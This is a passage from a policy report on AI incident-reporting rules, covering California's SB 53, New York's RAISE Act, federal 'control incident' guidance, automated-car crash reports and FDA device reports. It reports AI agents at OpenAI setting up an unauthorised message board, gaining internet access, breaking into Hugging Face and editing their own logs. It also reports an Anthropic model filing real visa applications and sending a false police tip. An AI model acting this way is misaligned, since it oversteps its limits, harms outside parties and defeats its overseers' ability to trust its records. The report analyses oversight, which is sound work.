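OpenAI, which had opposed both bills, asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. Its proposal would define such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

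OpenAI's proposal would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. The word "could" in its definition suggests that it might also cover some failed attempts. But the definition closely fits that one incident. The proposal would not require a report if agents deceived their developer, copied themselves to a hidden server inside the company or took over a public wiki that held no secrets, because none of these acts would compromise a third party's confidential information.

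Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* (2025), published before the incident, praises SB 53 for basing rules on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms and for leaving companies room to experiment. It also warns that reporting could become a formality that teaches regulators nothing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published after the incident, still defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

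These are good arguments against prescribing how companies build their models, but weaker ones against a wider duty to report. If lawmakers are to regulate only demonstrated risks, somebody has to tell them when a risk has been demonstrated. The Reason Foundation itself proposes to judge SB 53 by whether the information it produces reveals meaningful patterns. The law did badly on that test in the summer of 2026, when the state learned of a major incident from a company's voluntary announcement.

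Agents often exceed their instructions in small ways, so under a very broad reporting duty an emergency office would receive many minor reports and struggle to find the important ones. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, accordingly treat the triage of incident information as one of California's main early choices. They also conclude that the state will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

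The computing-power threshold is a separate weakness. The Reason Foundation points out that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so over time a fixed threshold will exclude models the law was meant to cover. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and aligned some key definitions with that state's. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison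 Foerster notes. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

The main remaining difference is the time limit. Under this part of the Act, reproduced on the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) page, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

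The second starting point makes it harder for a company to delay reporting. Suppose engineers find logs on a Monday showing that a model has deceived them in a dangerous way, and ten days later a committee of executives decides this was a critical safety incident. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee decided. In New York, the 72 hours would run from Monday if the logs were clear enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

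| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Reporting period starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that it occurred or has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
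| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Annual summaries | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours applies only to events that the law covers. The Hugging Face incident would raise the same questions there as in California, and if New York's officials read the four categories as California's do, OpenAI would not have had to report it.

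All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the Act's penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that trained a frontier model would break the law by hiding such an incident, but the attorney general could not seek the Act's civil penalty against it.

The office in charge is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the department that regulates the state's banks and insurers. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported DIGIT's first full-time appointment in September. On 10 November, DIGIT opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These companies will also share the cost of running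 the office. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

DIGIT can also make rules, which may include additional reporting or publication requirements, according to Wiley's summary of the Act. These may cover information after a critical safety incident, so the office could ask for a root-cause analysis, which the Act itself does not require. Whether the office could require reports on near misses is less clear. A developer might object that the legislature chose four categories of incident and that an agency can't add another.

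As in California, the public will not see the reports. Bot Mutiny emphasises that the reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law and that the Act gives injured people no new right to sue. DIGIT's annual summaries will contain anonymised, aggregated information and any changes to the law that the office recommends.

However, DIGIT can pass the reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue developers under the Act. A company that writes a frank report therefore can't assume that its readers will only want to learn from it.

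DIGIT could also pass reports to other states. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, so three states now have an interest in the same few companies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation to share confidential reports securely.

### Control incidents in the federal guidance

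*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains the definition that comes closest to describing what happened at OpenAI. Three federal agencies published this guidance in October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for what most people call "AI".

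In this guidance, a control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. Those limits can be implicit. The event can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it harms no one and affects nobody outside the company.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose an agent that handles a company's email sends confidential files to a stranger. The guidance would treat the leak as primarily a control incident if the agent sent the files on its own initiative, but not if it was following a command the stranger had hidden in an incoming message, a technique known as prompt injection. The two cases look the same from the outside, so a company needs good records of what the agent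 read and did to classify the event.

The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But an agent that made unauthorised payments or moved machinery without permission could cause a control incident without attacking any computer.

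A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If an agent escaped from its test environment and did nothing further, the federal guidance would probably classify the escape as a control incident, because the agent had broken its operator's limits, although most safety engineers would call it a near miss. A near miss under the guidance occurs earlier, for example when staff find that an agent has discovered a way out but has not used it.

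Under this definition, the message board and internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in late May would have counted at least as near misses and probably as control incidents. If OpenAI had followed such guidance at the time, both should have prompted questions weeks before the July attack. The company would still have had to judge whether the actions were "significant". The agencies list a common severity score as future work, and for now advise each organisation to set its own criteria.

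Three of the guidance's five stages cover what happens after somebody notices a problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) summarises two practices from these stages, on evidence and recovery. Under these practices, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write a report afterwards. They should also strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume work. OpenAI's quick restart of its tests after the outage in early July shows why developers should strengthen controls first.

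Tamper-resistant logs matter more here than in most investigations because the agent under investigation may have been able to edit its own records, and the agents at OpenAI did edit theirs.

In the last stage, which covers reporting, developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Developers should also set up a channel for outsiders to report problems to them. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July, when it had detected an intrusion but did not know whose model was responsible.

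Unlike the state laws, the federal practice lists publication separately from government notification. Under the state laws, a report goes to one office and may never reach another developer in a usable form. If companies followed the federal practice, other developers could check whether their own agents had found similar weaknesses. But the practice is voluntary, and the companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the strongest reasons not to follow it.

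The agencies regard this work as unfinished. In May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the further work identified there, including monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

### The White House's demand and Anthropic's disclosures

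While the agencies were preparing their voluntary guidance, the White House made a stronger demand. In early October, its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI developers to disclose any incident involving their models immediately and to fix any harm quickly. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. According to Hoefer, the task force is also concerned about jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The agencies' guidance is narrower, covering agents that exceed their limits without anyone's direction.

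The demand followed a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had told one of its models to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the incidents to the government, along with several other unintended actions by models during testing.

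In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. The police criticised the delay, saying that about two months had passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and told them.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip. Anthropic then took perhaps a week or two to tell the police, though the available dates are too rough to say exactly. A demand for "immediate" disclosure would shorten only this second period, not the earlier weeks when a police department might have acted on false information because the only company that could correct it did not know about the tip.

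The state deadlines have the same limitation. If the false tip had been a critical safety incident, which it almost certainly was not, California's 15-day period would have started in late September, and Anthropic might well have reported in time. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been harder to meet, but that period too would have started only when Anthropic had facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer deadlines to meet.

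A reporting deadline that ran from the date of the incident would be unfair to companies that had no way of knowing about it. It would be better to require companies to monitor for incidents. OpenAI's proposal for California includes a requirement to monitor models in training and evaluation, and the federal guidance recommends watching for unexpected activity. Reports should also give the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report, so that a regulator can tell whether a company was slow to notice the incident or to report it. Of these dates, California's and New York's laws require only the date of the incident on the reporting form.

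Neither of Anthropic's cases fits the state laws' definition, because neither involved injury, catastrophe or, as far as Anthropic's disclosure shows, deception of the developer. Both look like control incidents. The table compares how the definitions would probably apply to four events, whether or not each law was in force at the time.

| Event | California and New York | OpenAI's proposal for California | Federal guidance |
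|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised message board at OpenAI, May | No | Probably not | Near miss or control incident |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | No, according to California's officials | Yes | Control incident |
| Visa applications, May and August | No | No | Probably a control incident |
| False police tip, July | No | No | Probably a control incident |

### Federal bills and the state laws

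The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Mission Local noted in September. A task force can demand disclosure, but its statement does not have the force of federal law. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Incident Reporting Act would set federal rules on incident reporting. The Trump administration has promoted comprehensive federal legislation as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws, and Wiley considers the RAISE Act to be in tension with that aim.

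California and New York have both prepared for a federal standard. In each state, a state office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to comply, provided that the federal document addresses catastrophic risk and has reporting standards substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead.

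Including guidance documents means that voluntary federal advice could become binding on a developer. If a state designated the October guidance and a developer chose to follow it, failing to meet its standards would violate state law. The guidance covers far more events than the state laws do, so a developer would have little reason to choose it unless the alternative were worse.

New York requires a developer that takes the federal route to send DIGIT a copy of each critical safety incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. CounselStack's text of the California provision contains no such requirement, so a developer that took the federal route in California could stop reporting to the state.

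## Crash reports for automated cars and adverse event reports for medical AI

The state laws on frontier AI will probably produce few reports, but two federal agencies have for years collected mandatory reports on products that use machine learning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of crashes involving automated cars. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including those that contain AI.

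### The Standing General Order on crashes

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021) reported. The order binds only the manufacturers and operators it names, currently 106 companies. It covers Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). Level 2 systems can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay attention throughout. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least under some conditions.

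NHTSA eased the order in 2025, although early that year there was speculation that the new administration would repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. The table shows when a company must report a crash on a public road.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
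|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without this rule, a company could avoid reporting a crash because its system handed control back to the driver a moment earlier.

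The five days start when the company has notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. This rule leaves much less room for delay than California's frontier law, where the deadline runs from discovery. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

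The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. In May 2026, the agency decided to keep the order as it is and asked the White House budget office to renew its approval for three years (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). Under federal law, nobody has to answer an agency's request for information if the request lacks this approval.

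NHTSA expects about 5,400 initial reports a year on automated driving and 3,700 on Level 2 systems. The Level 2 estimate matches what it has received under the amended rules. NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with some redactions, so outsiders can study individual crashes. Companies may ask it to withhold three fields that an outside engineer would want when looking for the cause: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

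### What the crash reports reveal and miss

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose automated cars had been in 16 reported crashes, many of them in Dallas. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and struck objects that partly blocked the lane. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in every crash. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to replace software that could make them change lanes without yielding.

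Only one of the 16 crashes involved an injury, and it was minor. If companies had to report only crashes with injuries, as many proposals for AI would require, NHTSA would have received one report and could not have seen a pattern.

The order still doesn't cover harm without a collision. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA said that self-driving car companies must quickly deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A driverless car that blocks an ambulance can cause a patient's death without hitting anything. Some commenters had asked NHTSA to collect reports of near misses, but it refused because this would increase the burden on companies. The agency relies on complaints and news reports to learn of other problems.

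Reports on Level 2 systems are less complete than those on automated driving systems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page explains that some cars send detailed data to their manufacturer almost immediately after a crash, while others send little or nothing. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, so a manufacturer without such data may never learn of a crash, or may not learn that the system was on. A company with good monitoring can therefore report more crashes and look more dangerous than a competitor that collects less data.

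These gaps matter because crashes with driver assistance can be deadly. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that users of the driver-assistance product had crashed into stopped vehicles, killing three people and injuring eleven others.

### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

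Cruise met several regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff planned to play a video of the crash instead of describing it, but a poor internet connection disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order.

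A human driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise's car might not have been able to avoid the second. But a flaw in Cruise's software caused the dragging, which was what regulators most needed to know about. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the flaw.

Four authorities imposed sanctions:

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing safety and misrepresentation |
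| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty, a corrective action plan and extra reporting for at least two years |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report |

The fines total about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it ended the company's driverless service in its main market. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. A regulator that can take a product out of service has much more power over a company than one that can only fine it. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports on frontier models, has no comparable permit to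 suspend.

The Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise had filed its reports on time, so a regulator that checked only the deadlines would have found nothing wrong. NHTSA says it compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, but in May 2026 it declined to require independent verification because it would make reports slower and more expensive. That is defensible for cars, which crash in public, in front of witnesses. If an AI developer left something out of a report about an event on its own servers, there might be nothing to check the report against.

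### Device reports and the MAUDE database

The FDA requires a manufacturer to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is normally 30 days, but five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page.

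Suppose an American hospital used the triage model from the first section, and the FDA regulated the model as a device. If the supplier learned of the first night's near miss, it would have to report the malfunction, because a repeat could kill someone. But the hospital would have no duty to tell the supplier, so the supplier might never find out.

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million device reports a year. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single platform for all its products, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which was due to replace MAUDE in May. MAUDE data were still in use in mid-July, when The Capitol Forum published *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the new platform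 will make reports easier to search and compare but does not change manufacturers' reporting duties.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic assessment of this system for AI in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They matched FDA records of 823 AI devices to MAUDE and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a machine that identifies microbes in patient samples and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

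Many of the reports lacked basic facts, and AI devices did worse than medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location of a failure matters more for medical AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients. Nobody can detect this from reports that don't name the hospital.

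The categories were also unreliable. Manufacturers classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report gave any reason to think the device was responsible. One manufacturer reported an injury after its heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, but later found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Some of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips.

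Babic and colleagues would like an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This would make the categories more accurate but delay the warning. NHTSA's approach seems better. The company reports an allegation quickly and corrects the report when it learns more. The corrections must then reach the database, or researchers will keep counting deaths that the device didn't cause.

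Other studies found similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices and linked 489 adverse events to 36 of them. Totals differ between studies partly because researchers must decide which reports concern AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that its researchers had to screen reports by hand because the standard naming system for devices has no codes for AI.

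*From model failure to system harm*, a review of safety research on healthcare AI, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine learning devices. Of those reports, 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. But in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of safety incidents caused no harm. Although the two studies used different categories, the low share of near misses suggests that many never reach the FDA.

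Recalls are another way to test the reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled eight of the 16 devices with problems in both sources. This suggests that the reports reflect real device problems, although the numbers are small.

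However, these reports are incomplete. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in the same data, and 22 of those had no matching entry in either of the databases meant to warn of problems. Some entries may exist under names the researchers didn't match.

### Failures that the categories cannot express

A device report describes something that went wrong with one patient, but some failures of machine learning are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. Nobody can call this a malfunction, because the prediction left a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. But if the model predicts an 80% chance for each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its probabilities are wrong.

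Drift is a failure of this kind. A model's accuracy can decline because the patients change, for example when a hospital starts using a tool on people older than those in its training data, or because the relationship between symptoms and disease changes. In either case the software behaves as it did when it was approved, so it has not malfunctioned in the usual sense.

Differences in accuracy between groups are just as hard to report. Suppose a skin cancer model is right 95% of the time for pale skin and 80% for dark skin. Each missed cancer looks like an ordinary mistake, and MAUDE has no category for the difference between the groups. The model may also give very different results for two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way, which someone would notice only by comparing them.

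Doctors may also stop using a tool because it is unhelpful, and they have little reason to tell anyone. The FDA would receive no reports on such a tool and could mistake their absence for a good safety record.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. They also want manufacturers to check how performance differs between groups. These proposals would add regular measurement to a system that now depends on someone noticing harm, and regular measurement is probably the only way to find drift early. The proposals would work only if manufacturers could get outcome data from hospitals, because they can't measure accuracy without knowing which patients were ill.

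The FDA has moved in this direction but does not yet require it. Its 2025 draft guidance, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, advises manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to monitor medical devices that use generative AI. In November, the nonprofit ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged hospitals that buy such devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

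### Why counts need exposure

To calculate a crash rate, one must divide the number of crashes by the exposure, which is the amount of use. Suppose two companies run fleets of automated cars. In one year, Fleet A reports 40 crashes over 20 million miles, and Fleet B reports 10 crashes over 2 million miles. Fleet A reported four times as many crashes, but Fleet B looks more dangerous because it had 5 crashes per million miles, compared with 2 for Fleet A.

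The kind of driving matters too. Suppose A drives on quiet suburban roads, where human drivers have 1.5 crashes per million miles, and B drives in a crowded city centre, where they have 6.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 40 | 10 |
| Miles driven | 20 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Human crashes per million miles on the same roads | 1.5 | 6 |
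| Compared with human drivers | 33% more | 17% fewer |

Fleet B is safer than the human drivers around it, but Fleet A is not. A reader who saw only the figures 40 and 10 would conclude the opposite.

The Standing General Order doesn't require companies to report their mileage. NHTSA rejected requests to add this requirement, saying that the order is an early-warning system for defects and not a way to compare companies. This is reasonable for finding defects, since 16 similar crashes justified investigating Avride whatever its mileage. But nobody could use the order's public data to check Avride's reply that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. Companies already know how far their cars have driven, so reporting their mileage each month would take little extra work. NHTSA is planning a rule on the performance of automated driving that would, according to the Office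 of Management and Budget, identify metrics to track safety outcomes.

Exposure data are harder to obtain in medicine. The glucose monitor in Babic and colleagues' study had 275 reports, while a system that sends alerts about hospital patients' vital signs had two. Those two reports concerned emergency alerts that did not reach the right people, a failure that could kill a patient if it happened again. Without knowing how many people used each product, one can't say which was riskier. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 authorised devices by December 2025, but that count can't replace usage figures, because one device might analyse a million scans a year and another none.

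### What zero deaths can prove

A company may say that its cars have driven 10 million miles without killing anyone. To see how much this proves, suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of no deaths in n miles is then

P(0) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate r at which a record with no events would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 2.996. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

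For 10 million miles, the bound is 3 deaths, or 30 per 100 million miles. NHTSA estimated 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads in 2024. The company's clean record is therefore compatible with a death rate 25 times the national rate.

To lower the bound to 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death. To lower it to 1.06, the rate NHTSA estimated for the first half of 2025, the fleet would have to drive about 283 million. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, using the death rate of the time, and got 275 million miles. They estimated that 100 test cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

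Even a fleet whose true death rate was half the national one could easily fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of completing 250 million miles without a death. Showing that a fleet is clearly safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse, takes even more driving.

The rule applies only when n is known and every event has been noticed, and AI incident data often fail to meet these conditions. If a chatbot developer has received no reports of deaths, the bound is meaningless unless the developer knows how many conversations took place and would have heard about a death in any of them. A software update also changes the product, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

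### Waymo's crash rates and human drivers'

Because deaths are so rare, researchers usually compare more frequent events. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied the driverless taxis of Waymo, which Alphabet owns, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They counted the crashes Waymo reported under the Standing General Order and divided the number of crashes by the company's own mileage. They calculated human crash rates mainly from police records for the areas where Waymo operated.

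Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but this figure is much less certain because such crashes are rare.

The researchers work for Waymo, and outsiders get no mileage data from the order to check the rates. But the crash reports are public, and Waymo would take a legal risk by leaving out serious ones, so the mileage most needs an independent check.

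Critics can also question the human benchmark. People don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. If they raised it too much, Waymo looks safer than it is. But even if the true human rate for pedestrian injuries were a third lower than their estimate, the 92% reduction would still be 88%.

It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare with. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver in a new car is probably smaller. But for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, the drivers on its streets are the more relevant comparison, provided the taxis replace those drivers' trips and not journeys by bus or train.

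The results also apply only to Waymo, on the kinds of roads and in the cities where it drove. They provide little evidence about motorways, which the comparison left out, or about companies such as Avride. They also don't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Even if nobody had died in those 56.7 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the national rate.

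## Reporting rules in other countries and a common international format

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so they can only regulate models built elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines how 19 such countries and the EU regulate general-purpose AI. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no rule of their own that requires serious incidents to be reported.

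### The survey of twenty jurisdictions

The sample includes Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Five researchers searched official texts in June and July 2026. An AI model helped them find relevant passages, which they checked against the originals, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. If a full search found no rule, the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish countries without a rule from those nobody had checked.

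On serious incidents, they recorded 78 confirmed absences and 27 operative provisions. They used "operative" broadly, to include recommendations, parts of a Brazilian bill that has not passed, and promises to build a reporting system later. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates had no provision, while France and Germany rely on EU law. None of the countries outside the EU had a binding duty in force for model providers.

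Only six of the 27 provisions set a deadline in hours or days, and three of them are European. Two Indian guidelines require a report within six hours, and a resolution on AI in Brazil's courts requires one within 72. The other 21 provisions use words such as "immediately" or "promptly", leave the deadline to later rules or another reporting regime, or don't mention timing. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report. An authority would struggle to show that a company had broken a duty to report "in a reasonable timeframe", and might have no penalty to impose if it succeeded.

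Eight provisions send AI reports through a system that already existed for something else, such as financial crime, cyberattacks, data breaches or online safety. This is quick to set up because the regulator already supervises the companies and they know where to report. But the old system's trigger for reporting usually still applies. If a bank's AI wrongly rejects thousands of loan applications, the bank might not have to tell anyone, because there has been no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. Israel partly avoided this problem by adapting the trigger. Its money-laundering authority tells banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake gives them grounds for suspicion.

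Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses. Only the EU's Code of Practice and South Korea's guidelines for financial companies deal with harm that has not yet happened, and both are voluntary. But the researchers counted only duties triggered by serious harm, so they could have missed a separate rule on near misses. They also left out rules that don't specifically address general-purpose AI, such as ordinary medical device laws. They took their tests partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU does so well on them.

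### India and South Korea

India's AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 propose a national database of AI incidents in which reporting would carry no threat of penalty. A committee of the country's central bank made a similar proposal for financial companies the same year, recommending a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. According to Schwab and colleagues, India is the only jurisdiction in the sample to leave out penalties by design, while the others don't mention them.

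This system is built for learning and should suit the many small failures that a company would otherwise keep to itself. But neither proposal was in operation when the researchers finished their survey, and other Indian rules still apply. If an attacker uses AI to exploit a weakness in a company's computers, the company has six hours to notify CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team. Online platforms must report certain criminal material and can lose their legal immunity for what users post if they fail to act. A company's lawyers will therefore want to know whether another agency could use a report to the database against the company, since the promise of no penalty would then be worth little.

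South Korea's 2026 guidelines for the financial sector focus on early warning. A financial company should report to its supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could become a systemic risk "has occurred or may occur". Suppose a bank finds in a simulation that its trading model would start selling in a falling market, and knows that several competitors use the same model. The bank should report its concern even though nobody has lost any money.

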